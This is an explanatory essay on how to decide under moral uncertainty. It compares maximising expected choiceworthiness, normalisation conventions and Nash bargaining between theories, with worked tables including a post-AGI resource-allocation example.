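# How to combine moral theories under uncertainty: expected choiceworthiness, bargaining and property rights

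## Why moral uncertainty calls for a rule

Moral uncertainty is doubt about what is right or valuable that would remain even if a person knew every relevant fact about the world. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) give the example of Alice, who has £20. She could spend it on a pleasant restaurant meal or donate it to buy four treated bed nets, which would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Alice knows these facts but is unsure how much she owes to distant strangers. She takes seriously both a moral theory that requires her to give the money away and one that permits her to spend it on the meal. Reading more about bed nets won't resolve this doubt, and she has to do something with the £20 in the meantime.

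Seventeenth-century theologians fought over how to act under moral uncertainty, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*. Jansenists held that one must avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong, while Jesuits allowed an act if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the principle forbidding it. Philosophers returned to the question in earnest after Ted Lockhart's book *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000), and have since proposed several rules for turning conflicting moral advice into one decision. These include maximising expected choiceworthiness, which MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend; Nash bargaining between theories, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt worked out in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (2019); and treating each theory as the owner of a share of one's resources,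 which Lloyd proposed and later developed with Kaczmarek and Plant.

### The question a rule answers

In one sense Alice ought to do whatever the true moral theory requires, but this doesn't help her because she doesn't know which theory is true. A second case from MacAskill and colleagues suggests that "ought" must also have another sense. Susan, a doctor, has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human called Anne and a chimpanzee called Charlotte. The whole vial would either save Anne but leave her with a disability that halves her welfare, or cure Charlotte completely. Giving each patient half would save both but leave each with slightly less than half of full welfare. Susan is sure that welfare should be added up across patients. She is unsure whether a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing or for as much as a human's, and has a credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1)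 of 0.5 in each.

| Susan's option | Value if chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing | Value if it counts fully |
|---|---|---|
| All of the drug to Anne | 50 | 50 |
| Split the drug | 49 | 98 |
| All of the drug to Charlotte | 0 | 100 |

Splitting the drug is second best on both theories, so Susan can be certain that the true theory does not require it. It still seems the obvious choice, because each alternative carries an even chance of a serious wrong. Concluding that she ought to split the drug gives her no reason to reject either theory. It would if this "ought" meant the same as the "ought" in the theories, since both say she ought to do something else.

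MacAskill and colleagues use the word "appropriate" for this second kind of assessment. One option is more appropriate than another if a rational, morally conscientious person with the same beliefs and options would prefer it. A rule for moral uncertainty determines which of a person's options are appropriate given their credences, whichever theory is true.

Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, denies that there is normally a "should" that depends on a person's credences in moral theories, because it would excuse people who do terrible things out of a false moral view. Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, also denies it, arguing that what people should do doesn't depend on what they think they should do, and that wanting to avoid wrongness as such is a kind of fetish. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt assume that this "should" exists and ask only how it behaves, and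 anyone who wants a rule has to do roughly the same.

Simply following the theory that seems most likely is impossible when credences tie, as Susan's do, and can have alarming results when they don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who has a credence of 0.49 that the members of some animal species matter morally, and who could do them massive harm to give one human a very slight benefit. Under this policy, the 0.49 credence would have no effect on the decision.

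The policy also depends on how one counts theories. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Sophie, who could kill one person to save ten. She has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism, on which she should kill, and 0.4 in a theory on which killing is wrong even to save ten. Under the policy, she kills. But suppose she first learns that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions, and she divides her 0.6 evenly between them. Both versions still favour killing, but the rival theory now has her highest credence, at 0.4 against 0.3 for each version, so she doesn't kill, even though nothing relevant to the killing has changed. A better rule would have to take account of more than one theory at a time, and probably also of how much is at stake on each, as Susan did.

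### Putting numbers on reasons

The numbers in Susan's table measure choiceworthiness, the strength of the reasons that a moral theory gives for an option. Choiceworthiness need not depend on good consequences. A theory that strictly forbids lying can give a lie very low choiceworthiness however well the lie turns out. A rule for combining theories depends on how much information the numbers carry, which depends on the type of scale.

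On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers matters, so 50, 49 and 0 describe the same theory as 50, 1 and 0. Susan's reasoning would then fail, because it relied on 49 being close to 50. An ordinal theory can rank splitting the drug second, but there is no fact about how close it comes to first, and multiplying such numbers by a probability gives a meaningless result.

An interval scale carries more information than a ranking because it also fixes the ratios between differences. Rast (2024) illustrates this with temperature in *Does "Better Than" Have a Common Scale?*. To convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, one multiplies by 9/5 and adds 32. If April was 10°C and May was 20°C, May was not twice as hot, since the same temperatures are 50 and 68 in Fahrenheit. The ratio between two temperatures depends on where the scale puts its zero. Ratios between *differences* stay the same after conversion.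 A rise from 10°C to 20°C is twice a rise from 20°C to 25°C, and in Fahrenheit the two rises are 18 and 9 degrees, also two to one.

The same conversion works on a moral theory. Multiplying Susan's first column (50, 49, 0) by 9/5 and adding 32 gives 122, 120.2 and 32. In both versions, the loss from splitting the drug is one fiftieth of the loss from giving it all to Charlotte. In general, if CW(A) is the choiceworthiness of option A on some theory, then k × CW(A) + c represents that theory equally well for any positive k and any c.

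A theory need not be this informative. Rast argues that "better than" has no single scale type, and that some comparisons of value show no sign of doing more than ranking the options. But the three rules are easiest to state for theories with interval scales, so we start with those.

Even an interval scale for each theory doesn't determine how a unit on one theory's scale compares with a unit on another's. Celsius and Fahrenheit can be converted because both measure temperature, and anyone can check the conversion by putting two thermometers in the same water. Two moral theories may have no common quantity to check against. Susan's case is easier than most because her theories agree about Anne, so a point of Anne's welfare can serve as a common unit.

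Harman gives a harder example. Someone divides their credence between utilitarianism and Kantianism and could push one person in front of a train to stop it from hitting five. Even full information about how each theory ranks its own options, and about the gaps between those options, can't settle whether letting the five die is as bad on utilitarianism as killing the one is on Kantianism. This comparison matters because it can change which option wins when a person averages across theories. Suppose one theory puts two options at 10 and 0, a second puts them at 0 and 8, and the person has equal credence in both. The first option wins, 5 to 4. Doubling the second theory's numbers changes nothing about that theory, but the second option then wins, 8 to 5.

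MacAskill and colleagues call theories "unit-comparable" when comparisons of this kind between them make sense. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's approach does not assume that any theories are unit-comparable.

### From one mind to a society

Governments face the same kind of problem as Alice. MacAskill and colleagues describe a government that is considering a carbon tax. Its members know that the tax would make people alive now worse off and would, on balance, benefit people in the future, but they don't know how to weigh the two groups against each other.

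Suppose instead that a group is deciding and none of its members is in doubt. Six in ten are sure that future people count as much as present ones, and four in ten are just as sure that they count for less. The figures 0.6 and 0.4, which could have been one person's credences, are now shares of the group, and uncertainty about the truth has become disagreement between parties. In both cases, a theory's *weight* is the influence that a rule gives it, which is a credence when one person decides and a share of people or of power when a society does.

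Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, asks how an all-purpose AI decision-maker should act when the people it affects disagree about morality. Some disagreements are easy to classify. If Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed, their opinions are evidence about a fact, and the sensible response is an "epistemic" one that aims at the truth. If Carla wants to go skiing and Dan wants to go snorkelling, there is no truth to find, and they need a fair compromise. Moral disagreement could call for either response. If there are moral facts, people's views might be evidence about them, but those views might also be claims that a fair procedure has to respect, whether or not they are true.

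A rule that works for one person who is uncertain between moral theories can fail for a group whose members disagree. If a majority acts against the convictions of four citizens in ten, those citizens have a complaint and may also refuse to go along, whereas Alice overrules nobody when she acts against a theory in which she has a credence of 0.4. A credence should follow the evidence, but the number of people who hold a view may not reflect it. Robinson warns that if finding the right moral theory is like finding the right physics, a vote might produce a "folk morality" no more accurate than folk physics. A rule that favours whoever has most at stake also gives a political party a reason to exaggerate its stake, while Alice has nothing to gain by misleading herself.

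Other differences suggest that a rule may fit a society better than a person. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that theories in one person's mind bargain only metaphorically, and that there is no obvious fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. When real parties fail to agree, there is often a clear result, such as the budget lapsing or the stronger side taking what it wants. Societies also have fewer easy ways to hedge. A person with doubts about eating meat can order tofu. Weatherson, who doesn't think such doubts should influence anyone's choices, notes that a legislator rarely has such a safe option, since a ban on meat would seriously interfere with people's liberty and might lack sufficient reason.

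Robinson proposes choosing whichever of truth-seeking and compromise carries less moral risk, meaning the chance of going morally wrong and how much one would lose by it. This seems reasonable, but it gives a society little guidance. Robinson accepts that it favours neither approach in general, and people who disagree about morality will presumably disagree about moral risk too.

Much work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values, leans towards collecting everyone's moral views and adding them up instead of doing moral philosophy. Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that this only makes the moral commitments less visible. Somebody still has to decide who has standing, how to elicit and weigh people's views, and which procedure combines them.

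Their worked example shows how much can depend on the last of these. A moderation system must decide whether to remove a post containing the "Napalm Girl" photograph, which shows a naked child fleeing an attack in the Vietnam War. The designers mark each option on three considerations. Removal gets one favourable mark, one neutral and one unfavourable, while leaving the post up gets two favourable and one unfavourable. If an option needs two favourable marks to be permissible, the system may only leave the post up, but if a single unfavourable mark rules an option out, it may do neither. Combining people's opinions instead of considerations is no more neutral. Baum and Slavkovik cite Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no method of merging individual rankings can respect unanimous preferences, ignore irrelevant alternatives and avoid having a dictator all at once, so whoever picks a method decides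 which of these attractive conditions to give up.

Baum and Slavkovik want the assumptions stated openly so that people can challenge and revise them. They don't conclude that societies should stop aggregating views, but their argument implies that no one can defend any of the three rules as just a neutral way to record what people think. Even the choice between weighting people equally and weighting them by power is a moral one, and a society has to make it before it can apply any rule.

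### A case to try the rules on

In this invented example, an assembly has to allot a large stock of new resources in a post-AGI world, where AI matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Each member holds one of two moral views. View 1, which has a weight of 0.6, might put most value on creating new happy lives. View 2, which has a weight of 0.4, might put most value on improving the lives of people who already exist. The assembly can assign each unit of the stock to one of three uses: X, which suits View 1; Y, which suits View 2; or Z, which does fairly well on both.

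| Use of one unit | Worth on View 1 (weight 0.6) | Worth on View 2 (weight 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 5 |
| Z | 4 | 4 |

The assembly can divide the stock among the uses in any proportion. Value is linear in resources, which means the thousandth unit spent on X is worth as much as the first. If a quarter of the stock goes to X and the rest to Z, the average unit is worth 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 4 = 4.25 on View 1 and 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 4 = 3.25 on View 2.

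The same table also fits a single official who controls the whole stock and has credences of 0.6 and 0.4 in the two views. In both cases, each column gives the ratios of differences within one view. For example, on View 1, moving a unit from Y to Z gains three times as much as moving it from Z to X. The table doesn't set a common scale for the two columns, so View 2's numbers could be replaced with 10, 50 and 40 without changing the view they describe.

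## Maximising expected choiceworthiness and the problem of comparing theories

Maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) scores each option by averaging its choiceworthiness across theories, counting each theory by its weight. It then selects the option with the highest score. If the weights are w₁, w₂ and so on up to wₙ, the expected choiceworthiness of option A is

EC(A) = w₁ × CW₁(A) + w₂ × CW₂(A) + … + wₙ × CWₙ(A)

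Susan had a credence of 0.5 in each view of chimpanzee welfare. Splitting the drug therefore scores 0.5 × 49 + 0.5 × 98 = 73.5, while giving the whole vial to either patient scores 50. Under MEC, she should split the drug, which is the answer that seemed obvious.

### The case for averaging

The main argument for MEC is an analogy with choices under uncertainty about facts. Expected utility theory, the standard account of such choices, multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. MacAskill and colleagues argue that moral uncertainty should get the same treatment unless there is a relevant difference. If moral truths are necessary, a theory doesn't have a chance of being true in the way a coin has a chance of landing heads, but the same holds for mathematical claims, and we can still weigh those by probability. Someone who hasn't worked out the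 1,000th decimal digit of π should be willing to pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the digit is a 7.

They also describe someone who won't eat any animal that counts as a person and is unsure whether chickens do. This person can't tell whether the doubt is about what chickens experience, which is a question of fact, or about what it takes to be a person, which is a moral question. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, it could be worth spending a lot to find out which kind it was before deciding whether to eat chicken, which does seem bizarre.

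MEC also does well in *Jackson cases*, where a person should choose an option they know isn't the best because every other option is reckless. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) discusses a well-known example that involves only factual uncertainty. A hundred miners are all in one of two shafts, with equal probability, and the shafts are about to flood. Blocking the right shaft saves everyone, blocking the wrong one drowns everyone, and blocking neither drowns ten. Blocking a shaft saves 50 on average and blocking neither saves 90, so one should block neither, even though it is certainly not the best option.

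A moral version, with values from an example in Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, looks like this:

| Option | Theory 1 (credence 0.51) | Theory 2 (credence 0.49) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | −10 | 0.2 |
| Second | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Third | −10 | 10 | −0.2 |

MEC favours the second option by a wide margin. My Favourite Theory, the rule of acting on whichever theory one finds most credible, selects the first, which scores one point higher on the theory that is only slightly more likely and 19 points lower on the other.

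Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defend a version of My Favourite Theory. To answer the worry that its verdicts depend on how one counts theories, they treat two theories as one if the person is certain never to face a choice on which they differ. MacAskill and colleagues reply that nearly everyone would then have only a tiny credence in their favourite theory. They imagine Tracy, who has a credence of 0.02 in utilitarianism and 0.01 in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. The 98 versions differ only in rare cases, and all recommend the same option in her present choice. Under Gustafsson and Torpman's rule, she should still follow utilitarianism. Choosing the option most likely to be right would fix this problem, but in the table above it also leads to the first option.

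Kaczmarek and colleagues aren't persuaded by the analogy. They think a rule for moral uncertainty should look for the best compromise between theories, while MEC looks for the best gamble, and they note that MacAskill himself has described the problem as one of finding a compromise. In the Jackson case the best gamble happens to be a good compromise as well. The two come apart when no option does well on both theories, as in the assembly's choice if we remove Z:

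- X scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4
- Y scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6

Because value is linear in resources, each unit moved from Y to X adds 0.8 to the total, so MEC gives the whole stock to X. Kaczmarek and colleagues get the same result, with the same figures, for a donor choosing between deworming pills and soup kitchens, and they would prefer her to divide the money. They don't consider this a decisive objection to MEC. It seems more serious when a society is deciding, because the official with a credence of 0.4 in View 2 is only taking a risk, whereas the assembly would be leaving four in ten of its members with the worst result in the table.

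### Theories without a common scale

The scores of 3.4 and 2.6 treat a unit in one column as equal to a unit in the other, even though the columns have no common scale. If we double View 2's numbers, X scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.8 and Y scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.6, so the whole stock goes to Y. Y scores higher whenever a unit on View 2's scale counts for more than 1.5 units on View 1's. To apply MEC, the assembly therefore needs an intertheoretic comparison, a statement of how much is at stake on one theory relative to another.

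Many philosophers doubt that such comparisons exist. Edward Gracely called trying to weigh the importance that rival theories attach to an act "ultimately meaningless and fruitless", and concluded that one should follow the theory most likely to be right. MacAskill and colleagues report that John Broome described the problem in conversation as "devastating" for accounts of moral uncertainty. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also list Brian Hedden, along with Gustafsson and Torpman, among the critics who raise this objection to MEC.

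Even closely related theories can be hard to compare, because the same rule for matching their units can give incompatible exchange rates. Utilitarianism and prioritarianism agree that saving two people with identical lives is twice as good as saving one, so it seems natural to match their units by treating saving the second person as equally valuable on both theories. MacAskill and colleagues test this rule on two people whom a drug would give nine more years each. Suppose the prioritarian measures the value of a life by the square root of its length. If both people are 16, saving the second adds √25 − √16 = 1 on prioritarianism and 9 on utilitarianism, so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian ones. If both are 64, it adds √73 − √64, or about 0.54, on prioritarianism and still 9 on utilitarianism, so one prioritarian unit equals about 17 utilitarian ones.

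MacAskill and colleagues nevertheless think that many comparisons are meaningful, and propose that theories share a *universal scale* of choiceworthiness that doesn't belong to any one of them. On this account, two theories can differ on how wrong a lie is, just as two people can differ on how heavy a stone is. Kaczmarek and colleagues find this hard to accept for theories that differ in kind. An absolutist theory only permits or prohibits acts, while scalar utilitarianism only evaluates outcomes as better or worse, so it is unclear how both could place acts on one scale.

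Tarsney takes a middle position in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, looking for classes of theories whose shared principles are strong enough to support comparisons within the class. Susan's two views would presumably qualify, since they agree about the value of Anne's welfare. MEC would then apply to some choices, but not when someone is torn between utilitarianism and Kantianism. Even where theories can be compared, *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty* (2019) warns against drawing simple practical conclusions from moral uncertainty, partly because one can reasonably endorse different comparisons.

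### Setting the scale by spread

Even if there is no fact about how two theories compare, one can adopt a convention such as normalisation, which rescales theories to a common spread so that the values they assign to options can be added. Ted Lockhart proposed equalising ranges, by treating the best available option as equally good on every theory and the worst as equally bad. Andrew Sepielli objected that this is arbitrary, since one could just as well equalise the distance between the best option and the average one.

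MacAskill and colleagues accept the objection to Lockhart's choice but defend the idea behind it, that equally credible theories should have an equal say when nothing else determines how their stakes compare. They use total and average utilitarianism to show how a convention for comparing theories can fail this test. If we match the two theories' stakes in a world of one person, the total view dominates nearly every decision in a world of billions, but if we match them in a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people, the average view dominates instead.

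Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord argue that equalising *variance* is the convention that gives each theory equal influence. The variance is the average squared distance of a theory's values from their mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. To normalise a theory, one subtracts the mean from each value and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose one theory values four options at 10, 10, 0 and 0, and another values them at 10, 5, 5 and 0. The ranges are equal, but the first theory puts every option at an extreme and so has more influence over a typical choice. Its standard deviation is 5 and the other's is about 3.5, so equalising variance scales up the second theory's values by a factor of about 1.4 relative to the first's.

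Both conventions can let an option that nobody would choose affect the decision. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a grant-maker with four applications and two versions of utilitarianism, one that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans. I give the two versions equal credence and rescale each to run from 0 to 1:

| Application | All species | Humans only | Score without the rat study | Score with it |
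|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals for migraine research | −50 | 0 | n/a | 0.00 |

Without the rat study, both theories have a range of 10 and the disease programme ranks first. Including the rat study increases the first theory's range to 70, so equalising the ranges shrinks that theory's differences between the other three applications, and cash transfers rank first instead. Equalising variances produces the same switch. Both methods therefore let a hopeless application change the choice between two good ones, which shouldn't happen.

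Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest fixing this by measuring spread only among options that are not *Pareto-dominated*. An option is Pareto-dominated if some alternative is better on at least one theory and worse on none. Each of the other applications dominates the rat study, so it no longer affects the scale. But this excludes only dominated options. If the rat study were worth 10.1 on the humans-only theory instead of 0, nothing would dominate it. It would count towards the range again, and cash transfers would beat the disease programme by 0.92 to 0.91, even though the study would score only 0.5. Anyone who can add proposals to an agenda would therefore have some power over the scale. Measuring spread across all possible options instead of those on offer would avoid this, but then someone has to say what all the possible options are.

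Some theories only rank options, so they have no spread to equalise. For these, MacAskill and colleagues recommend the Borda count, a voting rule. On each theory, an option gets a point for every option ranked below it and loses a point for every option ranked above it. The scores are then averaged using the weights. In one of their cases, a judge must convict a man she thinks innocent, order a retial or acquit him and set off a deadly riot. Her credences are:

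- 0.35 in a theory that ranks the options convict, retrial, acquit
- 0.34 in a theory that ranks them retrial, acquit, convict
- 0.31 in a theory that ranks them acquit, retrial, convict

Under My Favourite Theory, one should convict. The Borda count gives conviction −0.60, acquittal −0.08 and a retrial 0.68. A retrial does seem right, because every theory ranks it first or second.

The count discards information when theories offer more than a ranking. In the assembly's case it gives X 0.4, Z 0 and Y −0.4, so X wins even though Z is nearly the best option on both views. Using the count for societies raises another problem, because members of an assembly can misreport their rankings to influence the result. MacAskill and colleagues set aside this kind of strategic voting on the grounds that it can't arise with moral theories.

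### Tiny weights and enormous stakes

Even if theories can be compared on a shared scale, MEC faces the problem of fanaticism, in which a theory with a tiny weight determines the choice because its stakes are enormous. A theory with weight w and stakes S contributes w × S to the total, so for any weight above zero, large enough stakes will outweigh everything else.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects aren't sentient and that trying to relieve their suffering is therefore worthless. But about 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, more than a billion for every human. That number is large enough to outweigh her tiny credence in insect sentience, so she devotes almost all her time and money to relieving insect suffering.

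Equalising ranges would prevent this, since a theory with a weight of 0.001 could then shift the comparison between two options by at most a thousandth of the range. But normalisation is meant for theories that have no real common scale. Heiyau's doubt is largely about a fact, and suffering gives her a common unit, so it's hard to see what would justify shrinking the stakes. That her doubt is largely factual also suggests that fanaticism isn't unique to moral uncertainty, since expected utility theory has the same trouble with tiny probabilities of huge payoffs.

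A defender of MEC can also point out that avoiding fanaticism creates other problems. Nick Beckstead argues that any decision theory that avoids it must be "timid", meaning that an arbitrarily large increase in a payoff sometimes fails to outweigh an arbitrarily small reduction in the probability of getting it. For example, someone with a guaranteed modest benefit could be offered a series of trades, each of which makes the payoff ten times as large but cuts its probability by one percent of its current value. Each trade looks good, but after a thousand of them the chance of getting anything is about 1 in 23,000. To avoid this outcome, the person has to refuse one of the trades, and it's difficult to say which.

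Greaves and Cotton-Barratt leave open whether fanaticism is a fault, though they find Nash bargaining somewhat more resistant to it than MEC. I think timidity at extremely small probabilities is easier to accept than Heiyau's conclusion, but Beckstead's argument shows that MEC's rivals can't avoid fanaticism without problems of their own.

A milder worry is that MEC demands too much in ordinary life. Giving most of one's income to fight poverty might be a duty and always seems permissible, so even a slight credence in the duty appears to make giving the appropriate choice. MacAskill and colleagues reply that a typical person should also have some credence in a view on which spending the money on themselves or their family is better. Whether giving is appropriate then depends on the person's credence in the duty and how much more is at stake if it is real. They estimate that the stakes would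 be at least ten times as high, so a credence of 0.1 would be enough to make giving appropriate. They suspect that the stakes would be less than a hundred times as high, so a credence below 0.01 would not be enough.

### Weights that vary with the option

So far, each theory has had one weight for all options. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, consider an AI system that adjusts the weights to its circumstances. In their example, a firefighting robot in a burning hospital can save either scarce insulin or a patient. The robot has little computing power, so its predictions about consequences are unreliable, and it reduces the weight of any evaluation that relies on them.

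Two theories start with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The first is act utilitarianism, which evaluates each act by its consequences and assigns 1 to the left room and 0 to the right. The second is a two-level utilitarianism, which uses rules where it has them and predictions elsewhere, and assigns 4 to the left room and 3 to the right. Only the second theory's value for the right room comes from a rule, so the adjustment raises that theory's weight to about 0.87 for the right room and leaves it at 0.4 for the left.

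- Left room: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2
- Right room: 0.13 × 0 + 0.87 × 3 = 2.61

MEC sends the robot to the right room, although both theories rank the left room higher. This violates the *weak Pareto principle*, which requires that if every theory ranks one option above another, the overall ranking does too. Ordinary MEC can't violate the principle, because an option that is better on every theory also has a higher average when the weights stay fixed.

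Szabo and Modgil regard the result as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined, and they don't consider it a problem. This is debatable, because an unreliable prediction is a reason to be less sure what an act will achieve, and one could represent that by adjusting the act's expected value on each theory. Lowering the weight of utilitarianism treats the robot's unreliable predictions as if they were evidence against the theory. The example seems to me a reason to keep uncertainty about outcomes separate from uncertainty about moral theories when building such a system.

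### Who sets the scale in a post-AGI world

When Z is available, MEC allocates the assembly's whole stock to it, because Z scores 4 against 3.4 for X and 2.6 for Y. Z still scores highest if we multiply View 2's numbers by any factor between 0.5 and 4.5. A good compromise option therefore makes the choice of scale matter less. But if we multiply View 2's numbers by ten, Y scores 20.6 and Z scores 18.4, so the whole stock goes to Y, the use that the majority likes least.

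No experiment could reveal the correct value of k, and each side would have a motive to argue for a value that suits it, because whoever sets the scale effectively decides which option is chosen. Equalising ranges would leave the table unchanged and select Z, but it would shift some of that power to whoever draws up the list of options.

The stakes of this choice could be very large if a post-AGI civilisation controlled the resources of many star systems. On an *unbounded* view, value keeps growing as good things multiply, so a flourishing society around one star is worth almost nothing compared with what is possible. On a *bounded* view, value levels off, and that society might already be most of the way to the top. Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, consider whether unbounded views would dominate decisions in their essay "No Easy Eutopia". They give equal credence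 to three views, with these illustrative values:

| View | Worst future | Extinction | Common-sense utopia | Best future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded | −1 | 0 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Bounded above and below | −1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Bounded above only | −10,000 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

They then compare a safety-focused strategy with an upside-focused one. The first has a 90 percent chance of a common-sense utopia, a 5 percent chance of a near-best future and a 5 percent chance of extinction. The second has a 70 percent chance of a near-best future, a 20 percent chance of extinction and a 10 percent chance of dystopia.

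Taking the table at face value assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future is equally large on all three views. If we treat near-best futures as the best and dystopia as the worst, the safety-focused strategy scores about 0.53 and the upside-focused one about −333, which is far worse than extinction. Another approach compares the views in pairs. On both the unbounded view and the view bounded only above, bad things add up without limit, so one could match these two views on the disvalue of the worst future. This multiplies the unbounded view's row by 10,000, and the upside-focused strategy then wins by about 1,667 to 167. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that equalising variance puts the safety-focused strategy slightly ahead.

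Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the face-value method because its results depend on the size of the universe. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe we could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this method, the discovery would have cut the unbounded view's influence over choices of a known size to less than a billionth of what it had been, which seems absurd. They tentatively conclude that unbounded views should count for more than bounded ones when all the options are better than extinction, but warn that such comparisons are "very thorny".

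They also mention an argument for the opposite conclusion. Someone who held an unbounded view but didn't yet know what the world was like would most want influence in worlds where it was possible to create far more value than in ours, perhaps an infinite amount. If theories get influence on those terms, unbounded views should have very little influence in our world.

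## Bargaining between moral theories

In 2006, Nick Bostrom suggested that a morally uncertain person should act as if each theory they find plausible had delegates in an internal parliament, in proportion to their credence in it. Bostrom developed the idea with Toby Ord, and *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord 2021) describes a version in which delegates negotiate before they vote. It is hard to say what deal such delegates would reach, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt set out to make the idea precise with a model of bargaining without voting.

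### How the theories bargain

In this model, each theory is a party that wants the outcome to be as good as possible by its own standards. The parties can agree on any of the available options, or on any mixture of them or lottery over them. To work out their agreement, one needs each theory's values on an interval scale, the person's credences, and a disagreement point, which is the outcome assumed to follow if the parties reach no agreement. Since theories in one person's mind don't literally negotiate, someone has to choose this point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider three candidates:

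- **The worst for each.** Each theory gets the lowest value that any available option has on that theory. There may be no single option this bad for every theory at once.
- **The random dictator.** A lottery picks one theory, with chances equal to the credences, and the person does whatever that theory ranks highest.
- **An outside default.** The person does nothing, for example, or does whatever is best on non-moral grounds.

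The Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash, is the option that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise each gain to the power of the theory's credence, so that more credible theories have more influence. If d₁ is the value of disagreement on the first theory, and so on, the score of option A is

N(A) = (CW₁(A) − d₁)^w₁ × (CW₂(A) − d₂)^w₂ × … × (CWₙ(A) − dₙ)^wₙ

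Options that are worse than disagreement on any theory are out of the running.

Multiplying the gains favours options that benefit every theory. In an example from Kaczmarek and colleagues, two equally weighted parties can either gain 4 each or gain 2 and 6. Both deals add up to 8, but the products are 16 and 12, so the even deal wins. The formula also avoids the problem of how to count theories. If someone splits a credence of 0.6 equally between two versions of utilitarianism that agree about the options, each version's gain is raised to the power of 0.3, and multiplying the two gives the same result as raising a single version's gain to the power of 0.6.

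The rule needs no intertheoretic comparisons, because rescaling a theory's values does not change how the rule ranks options. Suppose we replace a theory's values with k × CW + c. Its disagreement value becomes k × d + c, so c cancels out when we subtract the disagreement value, and each of the theory's gains is k times as large as before. Every option's score is then multiplied by the same number, k^w, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

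There is also a principled argument for using a product. Nash proved in 1950 that, for parties with equal weights, his solution is the only one that meets four conditions:

- rescaling a party's values makes no difference
- no alternative is better for one party and worse for none
- parties in identical positions get identical results
- removing an option that would not have been selected makes no difference

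The weighted version has to drop the third condition for credences to matter. Critics have mostly attacked the fourth. If a party's best attainable result gets worse, the party might lower its aspirations, and this could reasonably affect the deal even if that result was never going to be the outcome. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a well-known rival, replaces this condition with another.

### The assembly's bargain

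Without Z, the assembly divides the stock between X and Y. Let the disagreement point be the worst outcome for each view, which has a value of 1 on both. If a share s of the stock goes to X and the rest to Y, View 1 gains 4s and View 2 gains 4(1 − s). The product (4s)^0.6 × (4(1 − s))^0.4 is highest when s = 0.6, so 60 percent of the stock goes to X and 40 percent to Y, whereas MEC gave everything to X. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that the split equals the credences whenever there are only two options, two theories disagree about them, and the disagreement point is the worst outcome for each theory.

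The rule equally allows a lottery with a 60 percent chance of sending the whole stock to X and a 40 percent chance of sending it all to Y, because the expected gains are the same.

When Z is available, the scores are:

| Use of the stock | Gain on View 1 | Gain on View 2 | Weighted product |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to X | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| All to Y | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 60% to X, 40% to Y | 2.4 | 1.6 | 2.04 |
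| All to Z | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No mixture does better than Z alone. Moving one percent of the stock from Z to X would raise View 1's gain by a third of a percent and lower View 2's by one percent, which reduces the product at weights of 0.6 and 0.4. If each of View 2's units counts ten times as much, every product in the table grows by a factor of about 2.5 and Z's is still the highest, whereas MEC would switch to Y.

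Z keeps the whole stock as long as View 1's weight is between 0.25 and 0.75. At a weight of 0.9, the bargain gives 60 percent to X and 40 percent to Z, while MEC on the original scale gives everything to X.

### Choosing what happens without a deal

The bargain no longer depends on how the two views' units compare, but it does depend on the disagreement point:

| If the assembly reaches no agreement | Value on Views 1 and 2 | Bargain without Z | Bargain with Z |
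|---|---|---|---|
| Each view gets its worst result | 1 and 1 | 60% X, 40% Y | All Z |
| A weighted lottery picks a dictator | 3.4 and 2.6 | 60% X, 40% Y | 96% Z, 4% X |
| The stock lies idle, worth 0 on both views | 0 and 0 | 65% X, 35% Y | All Z |
| The majority takes everything for X | 5 and 1 | All X | All X |

In the last row, View 1 already has its best possible result, so View 2 has nothing to offer it. More generally, a party that loses little if talks fail is in a strong bargaining position.

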